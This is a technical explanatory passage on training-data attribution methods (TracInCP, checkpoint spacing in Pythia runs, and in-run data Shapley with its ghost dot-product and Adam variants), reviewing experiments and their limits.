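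Guu and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause by fine-tuning a model 32 times on different selections of examples and using 20 of the runs to predict the final losses in 10 others. The rank correlation between TracInCP's predictions and the real losses was 0.448 on COPA, a test of choosing the sentence that most plausibly comes next, and 0.040 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Scores fitted to observed loss changes reached 0.786 and 0.543. Both methods add up the effects of examples, so the gap comes from replacing observed loss changes with hypothetical ones. Scoring at every step instead of at ten checkpoints made little difference. TracInCP assumes plain SGD, which most fine-tuning does not use, and this may cause part of the error.

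With a recorded data order, a researcher can count only the times the model actually trained on an example. If the record puts a sequence in the batch at step 65,400 of a Pythia run, the researcher can load the checkpoint from step 65,000, compute the sequence's gradient and the test gradient there, and multiply their dot product by the learning rate at step 65,400 and by 1/1,024 for the batch size. A sequence that occurs twice gets two such terms, each computed at a checkpoint near that use. The checkpoint before the use is safer than the one after, because the later model may have partly memorized the sequence, which shrinks its gradient. The result is still an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how much the gradients change within a thousand steps.

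Knowing the data order also saves computation. Most of the computation in training goes into gradients, so scoring each of Pythia's 146 million sequences at one checkpoint takes roughly as much computation as training the model again. Scoring them all at 154 checkpoints would take as much as 154 training runs.

### Finding mislabeled images

Garima and colleagues tested TracInCP mainly by using it to find wrong labels. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and changed the labels of 10% of them. Each new label was the wrong class to which a model trained on the correct labels assigned the highest probability. They then trained a network on the altered data for 270 epochs and ranked the images by self-influence, which is an example's score when it is both the training example and the test example.

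TracInCP found more than 80% of the mislabeled images in the first 20% of its ranking. Influence functions and representer points, which both work from the final model, each found less than 50%. A random ranking would have found 20%. The ranking from the epoch 30 checkpoint had more mislabeled deer and frogs at the top, while the one from epoch 150 had more mislabeled trucks.

In 2020 this was a good result for a method so easy to implement. As evidence that TracInCP attributes behavior correctly, it is weak. When the training and test examples are the same, the formula reduces to

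$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \lVert \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z) \rVert^2$$

which is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. An image of a frog with the label "truck" has a high loss for much of training and therefore a long gradient. Any measure of how badly the model fits an example should find many such images. Garima and colleagues acknowledge that other methods detect wrong labels without any notion of influence. The test also never asks whether one image affected the model's answer on another, which is the question attribution is supposed to answer.

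Finding wrong labels also doesn't guarantee a better model. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) added label errors to language-understanding datasets, removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence on a validation set, and retrained. For TracIn, the share of errors removed correlated only 0.4 to 0.6 with accuracy after retraining, depending on the model. On Llama-3.2 1B, none of the influence methods they tried beat random removal, even when the methods caught many of the errors.

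### Later variants

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents TracInCP in its original form. Other researchers' changes mostly concern the length of the gradients, the optimizer, or which weights to include.

A dot product can be large because two gradients point the same way or because one of them is long. Examples that the model gets badly wrong have long gradients, so they can appear influential for almost every test example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, show that influential examples can also be missed because their gradients are short. They put 150 handwritten digits into a training set of 10,000 photographs and asked which training examples influenced the model's answers on other handwritten digits. The model had learned the 150 digits well, so their gradients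 were short and the standard methods consistently failed to rank them highly. Scaling every gradient to length one, which turns the dot product into cosine similarity, improved one measure of the ranking by up to 25 times.

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses cosine similarity for a different reason. It selects fine-tuning examples for particular skills, and dot products were found to favor short answers. An answer's gradient is an average over its tokens, and this average tends to be smaller for longer answers. But normalization discards the gradient's size, and a larger gradient moves the weights further. Normalized scores therefore no longer add up to the reduction in loss, which makes them better suited to ranking examples than to measuring their contributions.

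Xia and colleagues also adapted the score to Adam by replacing the training gradient with the update that Adam would make if the batch contained only that example. They took the optimizer state this requires from a short preliminary training run. The adapted score still ignores the delayed part of an example's effect, which is nine tenths of its gradient's total weight in Adam's average when $\beta_1$ is 0.9. It also includes gradients left over from earlier batches as if they were part of the example's effect. Deng and colleagues account for this carry-over, but their method follows each example's effect to the end of the run.

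The third choice arises because full gradients are as large as the model, so many implementations, including the CIFAR-10 test, use only the last layer. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a poor choice for text classifiers. Nearly all examples change the last layer's weights, often in opposite directions, so individual scores are large even where the changes cancel and the weights hardly move. The paper gives an extreme case from a small news classifier, involving the 102 bias weights, which are constants that the network adds regardless of its input. These had a larger total gradient than the other 21,120 weights measured but moved only about a sixth as far.

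Yeh and colleagues propose using the first layer instead, which holds a list of numbers for each word. Only words that occur in both texts contribute to the score, so computing it takes little compute, and the gradients still reflect context because they pass back through all the later layers. To test this, they removed the 10 to 100 strongest proponents of a test example and retrained the model ten times for each number removed. A toxic-comment classifier's score for the correct answer fell by 0.100 on average when they chose the proponents using the first layer, and by 0.013 when they used the last. This is much better evidence than finding wrong labels, because it checks whether the selected examples affected the prediction.

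Vitel and Chhabra dispute both the explanation and the general recommendation. They found little or no correlation between how much cancellation occurred in a layer and how well its scores worked for cleaning data. In larger models, early and middle attention layers, which combine information from different words, usually did better than the word layer. The two results are compatible because the best layer may depend on the purpose. Yeh and colleagues removed a few examples to change one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra removed 30% of the data to raise overall accuracy.

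## How far apart checkpoints can be

A score computed from saved checkpoints usually relies on gradients from a different step than the one at which the model trained on the example being scored. Pythia's checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart. The model trains on 1,024,000 sequences, or 2.1 billion tokens, in that interval, and a researcher using the released files has to score all of these sequences with the same weights. If those weights are from the start of the interval, the gradients are correct for the first batch but 999 updates out of date for the last.

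The size of the error depends on how far the weights have moved. If $c$ is the step of the checkpoint and $t$ is the step at which the model trained on example $z$, then approximately

$$\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) \approx \nabla \ell(\theta_c, z) + \nabla^2 \ell(\theta_c, z)\,(\theta_t - \theta_c)$$

A checkpoint-based score leaves out the second term, which is the curvature of the loss on $z$ multiplied by the movement of the weights since the checkpoint. A thousand large steps in similar directions can therefore cause more error than several thousand small ones that partly cancel.

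The one-weight model from the previous section shows the effect of the learning rate. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the model trains for ten steps on the point 1, which is also the test point. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first-order score falls from 0.100 at the first step to 0.015 at the tenth, because both gradients shrink as the weight approaches 1. The ten scores add up to 0.46. Scoring every step at the starting weight gives 0.100 each time, for a total of 1, which is more than twice as much. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same shortcut overestimates the total by only 9%.

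### Tests on handwritten digits

To test this error, Garima and colleagues measured how closely TracInCP matched the first-order scores from every step for 100 test images. The correlation of 0.978 that they found in their digit classifier does not measure this error, because it compares first-order scores with actual changes in loss at the same step.

A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the standard better than the last checkpoint did. By the end the loss has flattened, so the gradients are small and carry little information. Adding checkpoints improved the match, more so when they came from periods when the loss fell quickly than when they were evenly spaced. Garima and colleagues recommend saving more checkpoints where the loss falls faster, and avoiding the very start of training, where the loss fluctuates, and the period after it has settled.

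Hammoudeh and Lowd similarly advise choosing checkpoints where the loss on the test example changes a lot. A few of these generally work better than a larger number of evenly spaced checkpoints. The best checkpoints for studying one behavior may therefore be poor for studying another that the model learned later.

Better scores barely improved the detection of wrong labels. On the digits, scoring at every step found mislabeled images only slightly faster than scoring at every 30th checkpoint.

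The advice about placement applies only partly to language models. The digit classifier went through its training images many times, so one checkpoint from the middle could represent many of the times it trained on each image. Pythia trains on most sequences only once or twice, so the distance from that training step to the nearest checkpoint is what matters. If the data order puts a sequence at step 120,000, a checkpoint from step 20,000 is a poor substitute for the model at that step, however fast the loss was falling at step 20,000.

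### Measuring progress toward the final weights

Nishida and colleagues tested that distance directly in a language model, using a score that needs no test example. It measures how much closer an example's update brings the weights to their values at the end of the run. Write $\theta^*$ for the final weights and $\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ for the update at step $t$. The contribution of a batch is the reduction in squared distance to $\theta^*$:

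$$C(B_t) = \lVert \theta^* - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta^* - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2 = 2\,\Delta_t \cdot (\theta^* - \theta_t) - \lVert \Delta_t \rVert^2$$

If a model's only weight is at 0 and will end at 1, an update of 0.1 reduces the squared distance to the final weight from 1 to 0.81, so its contribution is 0.19. The first term is large when the update points toward the final weights. The second term is a penalty for the length of the update, since a long step can overshoot.

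Dividing a batch's contribution among its examples requires an assumption about the optimizer. Nishida and colleagues assume SGD, under which example $x_k$ adds its own push $\Delta_{t,k} = -\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_k)$ to the update. Its contribution is then

$$C(x_k) = 2\,\Delta_{t,k} \cdot (\theta^* - \theta_t) - \Delta_{t,k} \cdot \Delta_t$$

The contributions of the examples in a batch add up to the batch's contribution. Over a whole run, the contributions of the batches add up to the squared distance between the first and last weights, for the same reason that ideal TracIn scores add up to the total fall in loss.

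These formulas require the weights at every step. The version for saved checkpoints uses the neighboring checkpoints $c$ and $c'$ on either side of step $t$:

$$C(x_k) \approx 2\,\Delta_{c,k} \cdot (\theta^* - \theta_c) - \Delta_{c,k} \cdot (\theta_{c'} - \theta_c), \qquad \Delta_{c,k} = -\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_c, x_k)$$

The last term looks like a serious mistake, because it replaces the movement of one step with the movement of a thousand. Rearranging the formulas shows that the substitution is milder than it looks:

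$$C(x_k) = 2\,\Delta_{t,k} \cdot \Big(\theta^* - \frac{\theta_t + \theta_{t+1}}{2}\Big) \;\approx\; 2\,\Delta_{c,k} \cdot \Big(\theta^* - \frac{\theta_c + \theta_{c'}}{2}\Big)$$

Both versions multiply the example's push by the remaining path to the final weights. The exact version measures that path from the middle of the step, while the approximation measures it from the middle of the interval and computes the push at the earlier checkpoint.

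### Replaying three intervals of Pythia

To measure how much these substitutions reduce accuracy, Nishida and colleagues retrained the 70-million-parameter Pythia model through three intervals and saved its weights at every step. They sampled 100 sequences from each batch, or 100,000 per interval, and computed both versions of the score for each sequence.

| Interval | Gap relative to steps already taken | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
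|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Steps 10,000 to 11,000 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Steps 100,000 to 101,000 | 1% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The match improves because the weights change less between neighboring checkpoints later in training. Even at the middle value, the approximation could miss many of the most influential sequences. If the scores followed a bell curve, it would find about a third of the true top 5% in the early interval, half in the middle one and three quarters in the late one.

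The test covers only the smallest of the six Pythia sizes in the study, and larger models may behave differently. The exact score also assumes SGD, although Pythia was trained with Adam. The correlations therefore measure only the error from spacing out checkpoints. They don't include the error from assuming the wrong optimizer, which Deng and colleagues found to be large.

The numbers may also be too favorable for TracIn. Nishida and colleagues multiply a training gradient by the remaining path to the final weights, and that path changes slowly until near the end of the run. TracIn uses two gradients, and both go out of date between checkpoints.

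### What contributes early and late

Nishida and colleagues applied the checkpoint version to 18 training runs, sampling 1,000 sequences per interval. Six of the runs produced Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the other twelve produced PolyPythias with 160 or 410 million parameters.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 and then declined. Until about step 70,000, no more than 1% of sequences typically pushed the weights away from their final values. That share reached about 6% around step 90,000 and 8–10% near the end. In the other Pythia models, the average contribution also peaked in the middle of training, except in the 160M model, which had one high period early and another late. The share of sequences pushing the weights away from their final values rose toward the end in every size from 410M up, but to quite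 different levels.

The average declines late in training partly because of how the measure is defined. As the weights approach their final values, less distance remains, so an update of the same size and direction contributes less. The falling learning rate also makes the updates smaller. Neither effect can turn a positive contribution negative, so neither explains the growing share of opposing sequences. That share grows because more of the individual gradients late in training point away from the weights' overall direction of movement.

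Difficult text mattered most in the middle of the run. Nishida and colleagues divided the sampled sequences into five equal groups by how well the final 12B model predicted them, and rescaled the contributions within each interval to make them all positive. In the 1.4B model, the hardest group's share of the total rose from about 20% to 25% in mid-run, while the easiest group's share fell from 20% to 15%.

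They then used a classifier to sort sequences into 26 subjects and drew 100 per subject from each interval, so that common subjects would not dominate. In the first half of the 1.4B run, many of the lowest-scoring 5% of sequences were about science and computing. Later, books and literature became more common in that group, and science and computing made up more of the top 5%. An interview transcript was among the highest scorers between steps 5,000 and 6,000, and a passage of formal logic was among the lowest between steps 25,000 and 26,000. By step 107,000 the pattern had reversed, with a passage about physics simulations near the top and a fictional hospital scene near the bottom.

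This shift from literature to science in the 1.4B model did not occur at every model size. The lowest-scoring 5% changed in much the same way in all models from 410M up, but in the 70M and 160M models, science and technology became more common among the lowest scorers toward the end. The highest-scoring 5% showed no single trend across the six sizes. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly and finish training before the reversal. Chance is a less likely explanation, because runs of the same size with different seeds gave similar results, except for one 410M run in which training failed.

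TracIn-style scores did not consistently show the shift either. Nishida and colleagues computed them for the 1.4B model using held-out text on literature, science, computing and hobbies. Early in training, the highest-scoring texts came disproportionately from the same subject as the held-out text, especially when that subject was science. So a science text early in the run could be among the most helpful for predicting other science texts but contribute little to moving the model toward its final weights.

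Those two results are compatible because the distance between two sets of weights doesn't measure how differently the models behave. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the distances but leaves every output unchanged. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Matlin and colleagues caution that progress toward the final weights does not prove that the model gained a particular capability. The results describe which texts moved the weights along the path they eventually took, but they don't show that training on more science late in a run would produce a better model.

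The scores also depend on which weights count as final. Using step 140,000 of the 1.4B run instead of step 143,000 hardly changed the ranking of examples, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The correlation fell to 0.57 for step 120,000, −0.17 for step 70,000 and −0.55 for step 30,000. Much of this disagreement is expected, because four of the five intervals in the averages come after step 30,000. An update in those intervals that moves the model closer to its final weights will often move it further from its weights at step 30,000.

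### When influence changes sign

Gradual drift makes a score less accurate, and a text's effect can also reverse, so that it helps at one stage of training and does harm at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. When the network is first learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" helps it with "sparrow". Later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes it worse at "sparrow".

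Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. Lee and colleagues also removed examples only during short periods of training. The loss changed most when they removed an example in the period when its measured influence peaked.

They found sign changes in Pythia too. To measure influence at a checkpoint, they sampled many sets of weights close to it and checked whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together. Very early in training, learning to predict opening delimiters, such as brackets, also helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed as the model learned to distinguish between the two.

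If a reversal falls between two checkpoints, examples that come after it get the wrong sign when they are scored at the earlier checkpoint. Positive and negative effects can also cancel when scores are added up over the whole run. A total near zero may fairly summarize an example's overall effect, but Lee and colleagues point out that it can hide an important role at one stage. Reporting the score for each interval separately avoids this.

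### How many checkpoints a score needs

Other researchers have varied the number of checkpoints and judged the scores by how useful they were, with conflicting results. Xia and colleagues selected better fine-tuning data using one checkpoint from a preliminary training run than by random choice, and better data still using four. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) reports no consistent benefit from using more than one. In one of its experiments, networks trained on a selected tenth of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, reached 28.8% accuracy whether the selection used one checkpoint or 20.

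*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) has the most relevant comparison for pretraining. They retrained a 50-million-parameter language model on different subsets of a web corpus and checked whether attribution scores had predicted which subsets would work best. TRAK, one of the methods they tested, compares compressed gradients. On a set of science questions, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the real results using five checkpoints, and 0.06 using one.

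The single-checkpoint version also stored more numbers per gradient, 512 instead of 128. In a separate comparison, storing more numbers made the predictions worse, so this difference may explain part of the gap. Even five checkpoints gave poor predictions. GRASP, Min and colleagues' method, uses a single checkpoint but accounts for overlap between training texts, and it reached 0.42. It had the advantage of settings tuned using results from retrained models, but it still reached 0.33 with settings tuned on a different task. Having too few checkpoints was therefore probably not the main reason TRAK predicted poorly.

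More checkpoints can also help by averaging out noise. *TRAK* (2023) originally averaged over models from separate training runs, but on CIFAR-10, checkpoints from different epochs of one run worked about as well. For this purpose, the checkpoints need to differ from one another, and their distance from the training step that used an example matters less.

Widely spaced checkpoints are most likely to be adequate when the effect under study lasts a long time. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) looks for labeling errors in videos of surgery by following the loss across checkpoints. The chance that it ranked a wrong label above a correct one was 92.0% using every checkpoint, 89.1% using every second one and 85.7% using every tenth. Wrong labels tend to keep the loss high for much of training, so many of them can be detected even with widely spaced checkpoints. Errors in the order of events affect the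 loss less steadily, and detecting them depended more on close spacing. The method uses no gradients, so these percentages do not carry over to influence scores, but brief effects are easier to miss with any method that samples a run at intervals.

### Choosing a spacing for pretraining

After about step 100,000 of a Pythia run, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart appear to be close enough for scoring individual sequences. A wider gap might also work there, but Nishida and colleagues did not test one. Around step 10,000, the same spacing is better suited to comparing large groups of texts, because random errors in individual scores partly average out. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, it is too coarse to rank individual sequences reliably. Pythia has closer checkpoints before step 1,000, but their accuracy for this purpose is untested.

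The three replays suggest spacing checkpoints in proportion to the number of steps already taken. Keeping each gap to 1% of that number would mean a checkpoint every 10 steps at step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps at step 100,000. Covering a Pythia run from step 1,000 to the end would then take about 500 checkpoints, compared with the 143 that EleutherAI released for that period. A 10% limit would take about 50, fewer than were released, because the gaps could be much wider late in the run. This is only a rough guide, because it rests on three measurements of one small model and a different learning-rate schedule would change how fast the weights move.

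By this standard, the official OLMo 2 1B checkpoints are far too sparse early in training, and AI2's rerun is better for studying that period.

Researchers can check a particular gap without retraining by scoring the same sequences at the checkpoints on both sides and comparing the rankings. Close agreement suggests that the scores changed little in between, though it can't rule out a change that reversed itself. The test sequences should be ones the model did not train on between the two checkpoints, so that memorization does not distort the scores at the second.

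This comparison can also reveal a faulty file. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the released Pythia-1B checkpoint for step 116,000 appears to come from a different run. The checkpoints for steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly identical to each other, so a researcher can leave out the faulty one and use the step 115,000 checkpoint to score the whole 2,000-step gap.

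## In-run data Shapley: dividing credit during training

In-run data Shapley computes influence scores during training, at the step that uses each example. This avoids the errors of widely spaced checkpoints without saving intermediate weights.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a gain that several players produce together. Here the players are $n$ training examples, and $U(S)$ is the gain from using only the examples in the set $S$. Suppose that the examples join one at a time. If $S_\pi$ is the set that has already joined when example $z$ arrives in the order $\pi$, the share of $z$ is

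$$\phi_z(U) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[U(S_\pi \cup \{z\}) - U(S_\pi)\big]$$

The bracket is the amount that $z$ adds on joining, and the formula averages this amount over all $n!$ possible orders.

No other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Null player: an example that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
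- Linearity: if the gain is the sum of two separate gains, an example's share is the sum of its shares in each.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the gain from using all the examples.

In the original 2019 data Shapley, $U(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on $S$ alone. Computing exact values requires training a model on every subset, or more than a million models for 20 examples. Sampling subsets at random reduces the number of models, but each sampled subset still requires a training run, and random variation between runs makes the results noisy.

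Wang and colleagues proposed the in-run version in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. They accept that the older form is better for questions about the training procedure rather than one particular model. The older form also works for learning algorithms that don't train in steps.

### Dividing the gain from one step

Wang and colleagues apply the Shapley value to single updates. Suppose that step $t$ had used only a part $S$ of its batch $B_t$. The gain is the resulting fall in the loss on a test example $z'$:

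$$U^{(t)}(S) = \ell(\theta_t, z') - \ell(\tilde\theta_{t+1}(S), z'), \qquad \tilde\theta_{t+1}(S) = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

The paper defines utility as the change in loss, which makes helpful examples negative. The formulas here reverse the sign.

Because Shapley values are linear, an example's score for the run is the sum of its values at each step. Its value is zero at any step whose batch does not include it. By the efficiency property, the values at each step add up to that step's fall in test loss, so all the scores together add up to the total fall over the run. Linearity also applies to the test examples, so a score for a thousand test texts is the sum of the scores for each text.

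Each step in this calculation starts from the weights of the real run, which all earlier examples helped shape, so summing over steps does not give the gain from training a model on $S$ alone. A score also includes credit for effects that later training overwrites.

Dividing even one step exactly is expensive, because a batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets. Wang and colleagues approximate the gain instead. Under the same first-order approximation as in TracIn, each example adds the same amount to any group, so its Shapley value is its TracIn score for that step:

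$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

The second-order score adds a correction for curvature:

$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^{\top} H_t \sum_{x \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x)$$

$H_t$ is the Hessian of the test loss at the current weights, whereas the influence function uses the Hessian of the training loss. The correction matters when examples in a batch push the weights in the same direction. The slope flattens as the weights approach the minimum, so two such pushes together reduce the test loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value subtracts half of this shortfall from each example's credit.

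### Two copies in one batch

A model with one weight $w$, currently at 0, and test loss $(w-1)^2/2$ shows the difference. The batch contains two copies of the point 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the update sums the gradients. Both training gradients and the test gradient are −1, so each copy gets a first-order score of 0.10, for a total of 0.20. The update moves the weight to 0.2 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.32, a drop of only 0.18.

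For the second-order score, the curvature is 1 and the two gradients sum to −2, so the correction is $\tfrac{0.01}{2} \times (-1) \times 1 \times (-2) = 0.01$. Subtracting it gives each copy a score of 0.09, and the two scores add up to the correct total.

The definition of the Shapley value gives the same result. One copy alone would move the weight to 0.1 and lower the loss by 0.095. Adding the other copy would lower it by a further 0.085. Each copy comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets the average of the two amounts, 0.09. The second-order formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

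In a language model, both formulas are approximations. Wang and colleagues tested them on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, by comparing predicted and actual gains for random parts of a batch. The first-order error was generally below 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and below 10% at 0.0001. The second-order errors were below 2% and 4% at the same rates. Smaller steps should give smaller errors, but they also make the gains so small that rounding increases the relative error.

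Wang and colleagues also suggest that the correction lowers the score of a text that has many copies in the training set. But the sum runs only over $B_t$, so this holds only for copies in the same batch. If the two copies of the point 1 come in consecutive steps, the first lowers the loss by 0.095 and the second by 0.077. The second copy gets less credit because the model has already learned part of the same content from the first, while the first gets no deduction for having a duplicate. Symmetry does not require equal scores here, because the two copies act on different weights and so contribute different amounts.

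### The ghost dot-product

Both formulas require a separate gradient for each training example, which ordinary training never computes. Backpropagation, which finds gradients by working backward from the loss through the layers, returns only the sum of the examples' gradients over the batch. Running it once per example would lose the speed that graphics processors (GPUs) gain from handling a whole batch at once.

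Wang and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut called the ghost dot-product, which never creates the separate gradients in memory. They adapted it from research on differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one training example and requires computing the length of each example's gradient.

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs $a$ by a matrix $W$. The backward pass produces a second list, $b$, with the rate at which the loss changes with each output of the layer. The gradient for $W$ is the table of all products of an entry of $b$ and an entry of $a$. To take the dot product of two such tables, it is enough to multiply two much smaller dot products:

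$$(b\,a^{\top}) \cdot (b' a'^{\top}) = (a \cdot a')\,(b \cdot b')$$

If a training example has $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (3, 1)$, and the test example has $a' = (2, 1)$ and $b' = (1, 1)$, the full tables have entries 3, 6, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 2, 1, and their dot product is 16. The shortcut multiplies $a \cdot a' = 4$ by $b \cdot b' = 4$ and also gives 16. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, each table has about 2.4 million entries, while the shortcut takes about 3,840 multiplications.

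One training step then proceeds as follows:

1. The program adds the test example to the batch, runs the model on everything, and keeps the inputs $a$ of each layer.
2. It runs one backward pass on the sum of all the losses, including the test loss. No example's loss depends on another example's outputs, so the lists $b$ stay separate.
3. For every layer and every training example, it multiplies $a \cdot a'$ by $b \cdot b'$. It adds the results over the layers and multiplies by the learning rate.
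4. It builds the update from the lists of the training examples only, so the model does not train on the test example.

The third step takes longer for text, because each token has its own $a$ and $b$. The program must sum the products over all pairs of a training token and a test token, about a million pairs per layer for sequences of 1,024 tokens. In small layers, forming the gradients directly takes less memory.

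The second-order score also needs the Hessian multiplied by the summed batch gradient. This product is the same for every training example, so one additional backward pass is enough. On a single A100 GPU, training with first-order scores took nearly the same time as ordinary training, and training with second-order scores took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately. If the batch and the test example do not fit in memory together, the program has to split the batch, which requires extra passes.

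### GPT-2 and the Pile

Wang and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), trained on a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. They used AdamW for training but calculated the scores as if the optimizer were SGD, so the scores do not add up to the actual fall in loss.

Their first experiment tested whether a text gets credit only when the model repeats it. They chose a training text, had GPT-4 write versions that resembled it less and less, and used each version as the test example. The table shows the original's rank among about 320,000 training texts, averaged over three sets of versions. BM25 is a search method that compares word frequencies.

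| Test text | In-run Shapley, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an exact copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 2 |
| New text on a similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

In one set, the original was a Wikipedia passage about a band recruiting new musicians, and the new text was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. The gradients could connect these texts, unlike word matching. Wang and colleagues computed the influence function only on the last linear layers, which put it at a disadvantage.

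Rank 142 puts the original in the top 0.05%, but its contribution may still be small, because most scores were close to zero and only a few were much larger. The researchers also didn't retrain without the original to see whether the loss on the story would rise. Word matching remains useful for some purposes. In a separate test of finding training texts from the same source as the test text, BM25 scored about four times as high as the second-order method on legal documents.

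The second experiment tracked the scores for one mathematical target text over the first 10,000 steps. Scientific papers from arXiv received a much larger share of the credit than their share of the Pile. General web pages helped during the first few steps, then did harm, and finally had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that web text teaches basic grammar and common knowledge, which a model needs to learn only once. The experiment used only one target text, so it can't show whether other mathematical texts would give the same pattern.

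The third experiment is the most convincing, because it involved retraining. Wang and colleagues scored the texts from a 20,000-step run against the Pile's validation data, which the model did not train on. About 16% had negative second-order scores. They removed these texts and trained a new model, which reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original. Many of the removed texts were useless, including sequences of blank spaces from a collection of medical papers. Others looked normal and may have scored badly only because they differed from the validation data.

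This result shows that the scores can identify text worth removing, even when the formula is for a different optimizer than the one used in training. The procedure would save computation only if developers reused the cleaned data, because the scoring run was twice as long as the 10,000-step run that it sped up.

### Scores for Adam

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, replace the SGD update in the formula with Adam's. The main theorem in their paper contains only the running averages for the whole batch, so as printed it would give every example in a batch the same score. The formula that distinguishes between examples is in the appendix. With the sign reversed, and without the correction for the first steps, it reads

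$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \frac{\beta_1 m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon} \;+\; \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \frac{(1-\beta_1)\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The first term comes from earlier gradients and is the same for every example in the batch. The second term is the example's own contribution to the update, scaled as Adam would scale it. The formula holds $v_t$ at its value from before the step, so the second term is proportional to the example's gradient, as the ghost dot-product requires.

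The first term breaks the efficiency axiom because Adam applies the leftover momentum once per update, while the scores include it once per example. This doesn't affect rankings within a batch. Like Xia and colleagues' adaptation of TracIn, the formula also leaves out an example's delayed effect on later updates.

Ding and colleagues report several correlations that measure different things:

| Correlation | Quantities compared |
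|---|---|
| 0.06 | Retraining-based Shapley values under SGD and under Adam |
| 0.11, 0.74 or 0.84 | SGD-based in-run scores and the measured effect under Adam |
| Above 0.99 | Adam-based in-run scores and the measured effect of one Adam step |
| 0.98 | Fast ghost version and exact version of the Adam-based scores |

The 0.06 comes from comparing two sets of values for the same data and type of model, and involves no in-run scores. Ding and colleagues conclude from it that an example's value depends on the optimizer. That is plausible, but retraining-based values are noisy, and the paper does not report how well two sets of estimates agree when the optimizer stays the same.

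The paper gives three figures for the accuracy of SGD-based scores on a model trained with Adam: 0.11 in its abstract, 0.74 in its introduction and 0.84 in the experiment on a single run. The lowest figure may come from comparing two separate runs, one with each optimizer. If so, it also reflects differences between the runs and exaggerates the formula's error. A correlation of 0.84 would make the SGD-based scores rough but usable for judging a single step.

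The result above 0.99 confirms that the Adam formula predicts the effect of a single Adam step almost perfectly, but not that the scores predict an example's effect on the finished model. The ghost version is less accurate at the start of training, when its correlation with the exact scores was 0.75 over the first ten steps. Computing the ghost scores slowed the training of GPT-2 small by about 5% and needed almost no extra memory.

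The researchers repeated the paraphrase experiment on a small GPT-2 variant with about 1,000 training texts. When the test text was a lightly edited copy, the Adam-based scores ranked the original third or fourth on average, while the SGD-based scores ranked it 166th. In a similar test among 320,000 texts, Wang and colleagues' SGD-based scores had ranked the original first. The two papers used different models and amounts of data, and their results don't show why the SGD-based rankings differed.

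Ding and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring examples from 5,000 movie-review sentences and retrained a classifier. With Adam, accuracy was 88.8% after removing the lowest 10% and 87.0% after removing a random 10%. At 20%, the advantage shrank to 0.35 percentage points, or three of the 872 test sentences. The paper presents these results as evidence for matching the scores to the optimizer. But its SGD-based scores come from models trained with SGD, where they beat random removal by wider margins (2.6 to 5.2 points). A fair comparison would use both kinds of scores to choose data for the same Adam-trained model.

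### Later uses in pretraining

The best available check of in-run values against retraining-based ones used whole languages. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) treated seven languages as the players and measured how much each lowered the test loss in every other. Computing the exact values required training 127 models, one for each possible combination of languages. The in-run values came from one model with 50 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, trained on 50 billion tokens. The in-run and exact values had a correlation of 0.94.

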